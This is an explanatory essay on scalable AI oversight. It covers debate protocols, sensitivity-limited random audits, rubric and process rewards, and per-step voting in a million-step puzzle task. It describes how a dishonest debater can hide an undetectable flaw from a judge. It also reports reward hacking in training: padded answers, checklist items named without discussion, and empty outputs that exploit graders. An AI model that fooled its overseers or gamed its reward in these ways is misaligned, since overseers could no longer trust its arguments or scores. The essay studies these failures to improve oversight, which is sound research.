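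Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if a huge tree did understand something that none of its members understood, their good intentions would not automatically carry over to the whole. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols to produce fluent replies. The person can't use those replies to order the meal they want, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Checking the tree's members one at a time might not reveal a problem, since each could be following sensible instructions correctly.

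## Debate that checks one branch of an argument

Amplification has no step for finding mistakes, so an error deep in the tree can reach the top unnoticed. Debate adds an opponent who looks for them. One AI system, which researchers usually call Alice, answers a question and splits its argument into sub-claims. A second system, Bob, picks the sub-claim that looks wrong. Alice then has to split that sub-claim too, and so on until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. The person judges only that claim, at the end of one branch.

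*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a program. Alice wrote the change, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes the step that calls a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

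### When the opponent can always find the flaw

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that ideal debaters could help a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob then names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation is a circuit of s simple logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its output and two inputs.

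Both results assume that Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can find any error Alice makes. Real AI systems can't always locate an error, even when they can detect that one exists.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

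Their logical recipe shows how little skill it takes. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that nobody can easily check, and she makes two sub-claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Alice can split each sub-claim again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 sub-claims, only one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Bob knows that F is false, but he has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false sub-claim.

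Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that the number RSA-2048 has prime factors, without finding them. Alice claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. If Bob could always tell which half of her claim was false, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently.

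Barnes and Christiano didn't expect that example to fool anyone, since an argument about factors looks quite different from an honest argument about a primality test. They worried more about their physics debates, because for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, they could build a false argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one.

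If the judge rejected every long argument said to contain a flaw that no one can locate, many honest arguments would be rejected too. One honest argument about physics had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The debaters' confidence in the claims at the bottom differed only slightly, at most about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. When Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can still say that there is probably an error somewhere. The judge then sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and one who doesn't, which is also what the judge sees when Alice is lying.

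Barnes expected amplification to have the same weakness. If a tree contains questions the model can't answer, an overseer can't always tell it from a good tree without examining all of it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument was wrong. This requires the argument to be either small or robust, meaning that it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. Later work has mostly tried to define "robust" precisely.

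### Estimates instead of accusations

One way around the problem is to drop the branching. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. For the software change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

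Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the branching but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. In the corrected version from July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
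3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply a different answer from his earlier estimate, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
4. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the bottom, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Later rounds carry more points than earlier ones.

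Suppose Alice splits a question into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that sub-claim the same way, he is off by about one point, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

A dishonest Bob could now use the same trick on an honest Alice. Suppose her argument depends on 100 sub-claims, all of which are true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, but together his claims imply that her conclusion is certainly false. Alice gains very little by picking one sub-claim and proving it.

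To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Start from the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let each become wrong with a probability of at most ε, in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

In the example above, ε is 1% and the conclusion changes with certainty, so ρ is 100. For a more stable case, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To change that verdict, one sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong. That is a quarter of those in favour, so the smallest ε that can overturn the verdict for certain is a quarter, and ρ is 4.

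A dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable. Only an honest Alice needs stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. The 2025 version had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to earlier ones). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and fixed it by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

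The corrected guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question could still be wrong. Bob's strategy also has to adapt to Alice's, and the computation it needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q sub-claims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

### A random audit with a sensitivity limit

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a combining rule, a number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then goes like this:

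1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If the combining rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she gave before, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he gets from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-claim, and they return to step 2.
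5. After d levels, a person judges the one claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all her own sub-claims and find a way to split them that stays within the limit. If her original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every question.

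Bob only does a calculation and makes a random choice, so he never has to know whether a sub-claim is true, and an ordinary program could play his part. If he does know where the flaw is, he can go straight to it. The debate resembles a tax audit with a rule against returns that can hide a large fraud in a single line. Barnes and Christiano expected something close to this in 2020, when they wrote that people could trust only arguments in which a random search would find the flaw.

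### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity. Take Alice's answers to her sub-claims and call a set of them a sensitive block if reversing exactly those answers would reverse the conclusion. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible if the blocks containing any one sub-claim may not weigh more than 1 together:

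maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, with Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for every sub-claim i.

These weights describe the best way to hide a lie. If a liar picks a block at random in proportion to its weight and makes only the answers in that block false, the conclusion is always wrong. But each answer is false with probability at most 1 divided by the total weight, so errors are hard to find by sampling when the total is large.

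This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum subject to limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ to each sub-claim instead of each block:

minimise Σ tᵢ over all sub-claims i, with Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in B, for every sensitive block B.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its tᵢ. Suppose Alice's conclusion is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers would give the right conclusion, so her wrong answers form a sensitive block. Bob doesn't know which block it is, but he knows that it has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

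Some sub-claims deserve more attention than others. Suppose a medicine counts as effective if its main trial was sound and at least two of three follow-up trials agree with it. Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. Her conclusion is false if the main trial was unsound or if at least two follow-ups disagree with it. The best weights are 1 for the main trial and ½ for each follow-up, for a total of 2.5, so Bob checks the main trial 40% of the time and each follow-up 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false sub-claim. If he chose evenly among the four, he would catch an unsound main trial only 25% of the time.

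The measure predates its use in debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, note that it is within a constant factor of randomized certificate complexity, which is roughly the number of places a checker has to sample in a proof from someone they don't trust.

The weights are easy to work out for rules like a majority vote, because all the supporting sub-claims are interchangeable. A complicated rule for 99 sub-claims could have about 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, so Bob would need a way to work out the weights without listing them all.

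### How many checks it takes

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does social science research. It claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept this if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The sensitivity depends on the rule and on how close Alice's answers are to the point where the conclusion changes. For 99 sub-claims, some values are:

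| Rule and Alice's answers | Fewest wrong answers that change the conclusion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 claimed true | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| Majority, 50 claimed true | 1 | 50 |
| All must hold, all claimed true | 1 | 99 |
| All must hold, one claimed false | 1 | 1 |

In general, a majority rule has a sensitivity of 4 when two thirds of a large number of papers support the claim, and a rule that requires all n sub-claims to hold has a sensitivity of n. The sensitivity in the last row is low because Alice is now arguing that the conclusion is false, and her case depends on one sub-claim that Bob can check directly.

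Suppose the limit is 4 and Alice splits each claim into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels. The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. Bob reaches a false one with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The chance that k separate runs all miss is at most (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 5% after about 190 runs. Each run takes one human judgment and 297 answers from Alice.

So few checks are enough because a false conclusion requires many false claims. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 sub-claims are true at every step, a false conclusion needs at least 17 false sub-claims. Each of those needs at least 17 false sub-claims of its own, and this repeats at each step, so at least 4,913 of the bottom claims have to be false. If all 99 sub-claims had to hold at every step, one false claim at the bottom would be enough. Bob would have a 1 in 970,299 chance of finding it in each run and would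 need about 2.9 million runs for the same confidence, which is more work than checking every claim once.

These figures assume that the human judge at the bottom of the debate never makes a mistake. Li and colleagues treat human judgment as correct by definition. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs, so a single loss would be weak evidence that she is dishonest. The overseer would have to look at how often she loses, which is about 1% of runs if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she isn't. Telling those rates apart reliably takes several hundred runs.

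Repeating the debate doesn't help if people make the same mistake every time, for example by believing whatever sounds optimistic. Irving accepted this in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. Debate is a quick way to find the answer that a huge number of human judgments would produce, so if that answer is bad, the debate's answer will be too.

### Why no cleverer opponent can do much better

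Li and colleagues also proved that other protocols can't reduce the number of checks by much. Suppose an argument has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an ε of 5%, that is at least 58 questions, so 190 runs is at most about three times the minimum.

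The proof uses the liar's side of the linear program. However the checker chooses its questions, some set of bottom claims would reverse the conclusion if they were false, and the checker rarely asks about any of them. A checker that asks m questions hits that set with probability at most m/ρᵈ, and if it misses, the true argument and the false one look the same to it.

The bound counts every question about what a person would say, whether Bob settles it himself or passes it to the judge. The 2023 protocol, for instance, needs only one human judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 bottom claims.

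The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that everyone learns about human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Some famous proof methods do much better by using the inner workings of the computation they check, but nobody has a description of human judgment that would allow this. The second is that the questions at the bottom are all different. If 99 sub-claims all depended on the same question, one answer would settle them.

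The theorem also applies to one given way of splitting the question. Alice may be able to reduce the work required by finding another split that depends less on each part, and the protocol gives her a reason to look for one.

### Checking claims and checking actions

Each sub-claim is true or false whatever happens to the others. Finding out whether paper 12 supports a conclusion, for example, doesn't change whether paper 40 does. A judge can therefore check the sub-claims in any order and never has to recheck one. This makes the interaction here different from clobbering, in which one action undoes a condition that another part of the plan needs. Checking a random sample is useful only because the facts stay fixed. If a worker could still change them after the judge looked, a passed check would be weak evidence about the final result.

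The parts interact instead in the rule that combines them. Whether an error on paper 12 matters depends on the other papers. If 66 papers support the conclusion, one error makes no difference, but if only 50 do, any error among them reverses it. A judge who sees only paper 12 can judge it correctly and still not know how much the conclusion depends on it. Bob sees all of Alice's answers, so he supplies that information when he calculates the weights.

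An overseer can turn actions into claims by keeping a complete record of the work and waiting until it is finished. "The integration still worked after step 40" is then a fixed fact about the past. But a plan usually works only if every step does, so a 30-step plan becomes 30 claims that must all hold. The rule that combines them has a sensitivity of 30, so this approach replaces the problem of clobbering with a combining rule that is hard to audit by sampling.

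### When the rule itself is wrong

Everything above depends on the combining rule giving the right conclusion whenever all the sub-claims have the right answers. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple, that everyone accepts it in advance, and that a person can easily verify that it fits each way of splitting a question. The rule may reject a split that is hard to verify, even if the split is fine, and Alice then loses if she proposes it.

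This is a strong assumption for work that overseers find difficult. In the weekend trip to Lisbon, both prices were right, but the flight landed after the hotel had stopped admitting guests. Someone who accepted the rule "the trip works if the two prices fit the budget" would draw a wrong conclusion from two true sub-claims. Bob could object that the argument was too sensitive or pick one of the prices, but neither move would reveal the problem. A majority of papers can mislead in the same way if they all rely on the same faulty data.

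Barnes and Christiano had added a question for this to their own debates. In each round, Bob could dispute whether Alice's sub-claims supported her answer, instead of disputing one of the sub-claims. In the newer protocol, the person who approves each split has to notice anything missing without an opponent to point it out.

Alice could instead list the missing conditions as further sub-claims, such as "the flight lands before the hotel stops admitting guests", though someone has to think of them first. If the conclusion fails whenever such a condition fails, each one adds 1 to the sensitivity. Ten such conditions would raise the sensitivity of an argument with 66 supporting papers out of 99 from about 3.9 to 13.9. If every step over three levels had ten conditions, Bob would catch a false answer about once in 2,700 runs instead of once in 59. That is still far better than checking everything,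 but the number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of ways the parts can interfere with one another.

### Long deductions

A proof with 1,024 steps fails if any step is wrong, so its sensitivity is 1,024 if Alice lists all the steps at once. She could instead claim that the first half and the second half are both correct, then split the disputed half in two, and so on for ten levels. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, well within a limit of 4, but Bob's chance of ending up at the faulty step is still 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A long deduction may therefore pass the limit at each level, but this saves an overseer no work compared with reading every step.

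This may not matter much for mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all important questions fall into one of these two groups.

Many ordinary tasks seem to fall into neither. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, open with the example of a long legal contract in which a person would have to verify every passage. No computer can check whether a clause is fair, and one bad clause can make the contract worthless. Taken literally, this means a contract with 200 clauses has a sensitivity of 200, so sampling doesn't help.

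Chen, Kalai and Xi show that a single AI system, with no opponent, can prove a result to a checker who samples its answers, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of those answers were wrong. If that share is ε, the number of human judgments grows roughly with 1/ε. If every answer matters, the checker generally has to check them all. The system also has to describe the whole computation exactly at the start, whereas Alice can choose her sub-claims as she goes.

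They suggest adding redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgment more reliable if people's errors are independent. But it protects only against misjudging a clause, and a clause that really is bad still ruins the contract however many people check it. To lower the sensitivity itself, Alice needs a second line of argument that would hold even if the first failed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for software, where Alice supplies many tests of the behaviour people want so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

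No one knows how often such arguments exist. Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate in 2025, but said it did not solve her original examples and excluded any argument where errors can accumulate. She also thought her honest debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that experiments since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect the problem.

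*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the early debate experiments mainly used reading comprehension tasks, with judges who could see only short quotes from the text. When the judge was a weaker language model and nothing was hidden from it, debate did not do significantly better than asking that model the question directly.

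## Grading by separate criteria or separate steps

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning need a score for every answer it tries, often more than a hundred thousand, whereas a debate produces one verdict at a time. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model can learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring. A program can often check mathematics or code but not most medical advice, so developers split the grading of such advice into parts.

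One way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader model checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the results as follows:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and a grader had to be able to judge each one in isolation. One sample question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but giving all of it quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours. An answer that recommended the full 780 could still earn 8 of the 22 available points for using the right formula and the patient's data.

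The other way is process supervision, which scores each step of the model's reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where each term scores one step given the question and the earlier steps. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It takes little effort to compute, but it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Process supervision usually relies on a process reward model, which developers train, for example on human labels, to score steps.

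### When adding up scores is correct

Economists and decision analysts worked out long ago when a sum of separate scores ranks things correctly. Let x₁ to xₙ be features of an answer, such as its accuracy, completeness and clarity. An additive value function has the form

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

This is the simplest kind of separable objective. It requires mutual preferential independence, which *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* defines as the condition that trade-offs within any group of features depend only on that group. If a patient would accept a less clear answer in exchange for a more complete one, they would have to accept the same exchange whether or not the answer was accurate. That seems doubtful, since few people would give up clarity for completeness when the advice is wrong.

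*Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu, 1959) shows that mutual preferential independence is enough for such a sum if preferences are continuous and at least three features matter. With only two features, an extra condition is necessary. In 1968, William Gorman showed that if two overlapping groups of features are each independent of the rest, then so are their union, their intersection and the part of each group outside the other. For ten features, it is therefore enough to check nine overlapping pairs instead of all 1,022 possible groups. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought these ideas to decision analysts in a 1976 textbook.

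The standard theorems don't quite fit rubrics because they assume that features can vary smoothly, as Gonzales points out, and most rubric criteria are yes-or-no. For yes-or-no criteria, independence is still necessary for suitable weights to exist, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

Training also needs more than a correct ranking, because it depends on average scores and therefore on the size of the differences between answers. Suppose an answer's true value is its accuracy multiplied by its clarity, each on a scale from 1 to 3. The sum of the logarithms of accuracy and clarity ranks all answers correctly. One model always gets 2 on both, while another gets 1 on both half the time and 3 on both the rest of the time. The second model is better, with an average true value of 5 against 4. But its average sum of logarithms is lower, at about 1.10 against 1.39, so training on that sum would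 favour the first. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some published papers justify a sum by independence alone, without the further assumptions about strength of preference.

If the conditions for a sum fail, there are weaker rules to fall back on:

- **Score some features together.** If only the first two features interact, V = v₁₂(x₁, x₂) + v₃(x₃) + … still works. One checker has to see both x₁ and x₂.
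- **Let the groups overlap.** V = v₁₂(x₁, x₂) + v₂₃(x₂, x₃) works if the first and third features are independent once the second is fixed.
- **Add a product.** V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + k·v₁(x₁)·v₂(x₂) has one extra number, k, for the interaction. It suits cases where preferences between gambles on either feature don't depend on the other.

If none of these fits, someone has to judge complete answers. Most rating systems are designed without checking whether one fits. Peter Fishburn observed in 1965, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly.

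### Two drugs that are dangerous together

Suppose a man asks what to take for chest pain during exercise and for erectile dysfunction. Nitroglycerin can relieve the first and sildenafil (Viagra) can treat the second, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A rubric gives three points per complaint for a suitable drug and four points for correct doses, warning signs and clear language. An answer that recommends both drugs gets 10 out of 10, while one that recommends nitroglycerin, warns against sildenafil and tells him to ask his doctor about alternatives gets 7.

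Changing the weights or requiring every criterion to pass can't fix this. As with parts that have to match, no combining rule works if a better score on one part can never lower the total. More sophisticated rules run into the same problem. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, which raised average scores by 1.7 points over standard training. But the method assumes that meeting an additional criterion never indicates a worse answer.

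One fix is to add a criterion for the interaction, such as "does not recommend nitroglycerin and sildenafil together". In this example, the new criterion has to be worth more than three points, or the dangerous answer will still score at least as well as the safe one. It is easy to set the weight too low. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and "pitfall" criteria, which cover things to avoid, a weight of 0.9. If both drug criteria were essential and the interaction criterion were a pitfall, the dangerous answer would score 2.0 on these three criteria and the safe one 1.9.

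A veto, which sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails the interaction criterion, avoids the need to choose a weight. The dangerous answer then gets no reward, but neither does a good answer if the grader mistakenly fails it on that criterion.

Both repairs depend on someone listing the dangerous combination. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations in total. Most are harmless, and pharmacists have databases of known interactions, but nobody has a similar database for advice in general. Developers can instead add criteria as problems appear. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that writes new negative rules when it detects a model exploiting the rubric during training. This leaves fewer combinations to list in advance, but the system can add a rule only after the model makes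 the mistake and the system detects it.

A grader who reads the whole answer and gives it an overall grade doesn't need a list. This works if the grader knows about the interaction and notices it, but the feedback is less precise. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a single overall verdict can't show which criterion was responsible for it.

I think the best fix here is a single broad criterion, "all the recommended drugs are safe to take together". This covers every combination of the drugs, and the grader needs to see only the patient's details and the full list of drugs. The grader still needs the right knowledge, but the criterion focuses their attention on the problem.

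### Where rubrics beat a single score

Gunjal and colleagues found that grading with a rubric can work much better than asking a grader for a score out of ten. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the grader used in training had only the question and the answer. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader also had a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference answer.

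In that last version, though, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up separate scores. This was the strongest method overall in the main experiments, ahead of the weighted sum. The results support writing the criteria down more than they support scoring them separately. The test also used rubrics, which may have favoured models trained on them, but those models improved on multiple-choice science questions too.

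The researchers also asked models of different sizes to tell good medical answers from versions deliberately made worse. A rubric improved accuracy at every size, especially for the smallest models. This matters for oversight because the grader may well be less capable than the system it grades.

The trained model scored 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfall criteria are hard to write because whoever writes them has to predict how the model will fail. Interaction criteria are probably hard to write for the same reason.

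### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A model can exploit a rubric even when the criteria don't interact. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check its verdicts. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

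A better grader didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The gaps are mostly missing criteria, and a developer could write a criterion against padding without referring to any other criterion.

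To measure the damage from adding up the scores on separate criteria, researchers have to keep the criteria the same while changing how the scores are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such an experiment with Qwen3-4B, another small model. It measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria) and appropriateness (the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training). The criteria stayed the same in every row of the table except the last, where the researchers also rewrote them and added conditions that cancel a group's credit.

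| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, credit only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with cancelling conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A model trained on the weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor. The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing answers and rescoring them. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

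Training on the sum of the criterion scores lowered appropriateness by 28 points, and changing only the combining rule recovered 9 to 11 of them. Roughly a third of the loss therefore seems to come from adding up the scores. This part is an interaction between criteria, because a reminder to give a baby fluids is worth much less if the answer fails to send a seriously ill baby to hospital. The one-third estimate could be too high, since a grader who scores the whole list at once may also mark down padding that no criterion mentions. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from gaps in the rubric. The effect also depends on the task, since training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks.

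Wording can account for some apparent interactions. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies criteria that should count only if another criterion holds. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. The paper's method reduces the credit without removing it entirely. If the grader gives 0.9 for evidence and 0.1 for the facts, and correct facts are a strong prerequisite, the evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

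Across three benchmarks and two models, the plain sum averaged 66.5 and this method averaged 73.3. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria and then using a plain sum gave 70.2, so clearer wording accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. A strict version, which gave no credit unless the prerequisite held, did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues think it withheld valid credit when the grader was unsure, which is a reason to save vetoes for serious dangers that a grader can identify reliably. Their method doesn't cover the two-drug case, because it reduces credit when something is missing, and the problem in that case is that both drugs are present.

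*From Structure to Validity* (2026) concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than the rule for combining scores. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried several ways of weighting and grouping the scores, and found no consistent improvement. But it compared ways of grading answers, and a sum can grade ordinary answers well and still be a poor training target. In *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, only 2.4% of the answers that a sum ranked in the top quarter had a critical failure, while three other rules let none through. A failure that rare hardly affects an average grade, but a model in training can learn to produce it more often if that raises its score.

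### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Adding up scores for reasoning steps can fail even faster. Suppose a solution has five good introductory steps worth 1 point each and then a wrong step worth −1. Its total is 4, while a correct three-step solution gets only 3. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step, which would give these solutions −1 and 1. This suits mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin the answer and extra good steps can't make up for it.

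They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules. When the rule used the sum, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. When the rule used the lowest score, the model averaged roughly 48%, about as well as a model trained only on whether the final answer was correct. On one of the tests, it reached the same accuracy as that model in about 30% of the training steps.

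A step grader sees more than a grader that checks a criterion in isolation. If one step recommends nitroglycerin and a later step recommends sildenafil, the grader can see both when it scores the later one. But it can't see the steps that follow. Late in training, Cheng and colleagues' model began to give empty answers or write things like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The grader scored these highly because it couldn't tell that no solution would follow.

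Checking some final answers as well largely prevented this. When the researchers supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from a single test, but the other two models they trained also scored two to three points higher than with step scores alone.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found that scoring steps can improve answers while making the reasoning less coherent. They trained a very small model on school mathematics problems. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, so a correct calculation could earn credit even if it contradicted the step before it. Training with this reward produced 63.7% correct answers, compared with 53.8% for an outcome reward. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions from process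 training were free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, compared with 40% from outcome training.

A reward that gave 90% of the weight to the steps and 10% to the final answer produced 61.1% correct answers, and 60% of the sampled solutions were coherent. Reversing those weights produced only 49.3% correct answers, fewer than either reward produced alone, so adding the two scores does not guarantee the benefits of both.

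## A million-step puzzle and a tax ruling, both split finely

Scoring reasoning steps separately can reward steps that contradict one another. Yet a system called MAKER solved a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake by handling each step separately. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER completed the shortest solution for 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

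In earlier tests, models had to write out the whole list of moves. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. MAKER instead makes a new call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call receives the position of all the disks, the previous move and a strategy. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call.

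### Why each move needs a vote

Suppose a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly GPT-4.1-mini's error rate when its answers were short. Over the whole puzzle, it would make about 1,049 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, its error rate could be no higher than about one move in 20 million.

MAKER therefore asks for each move several times. It counts identical answers and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote has an independent probability e of being wrong, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

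P = 1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ).

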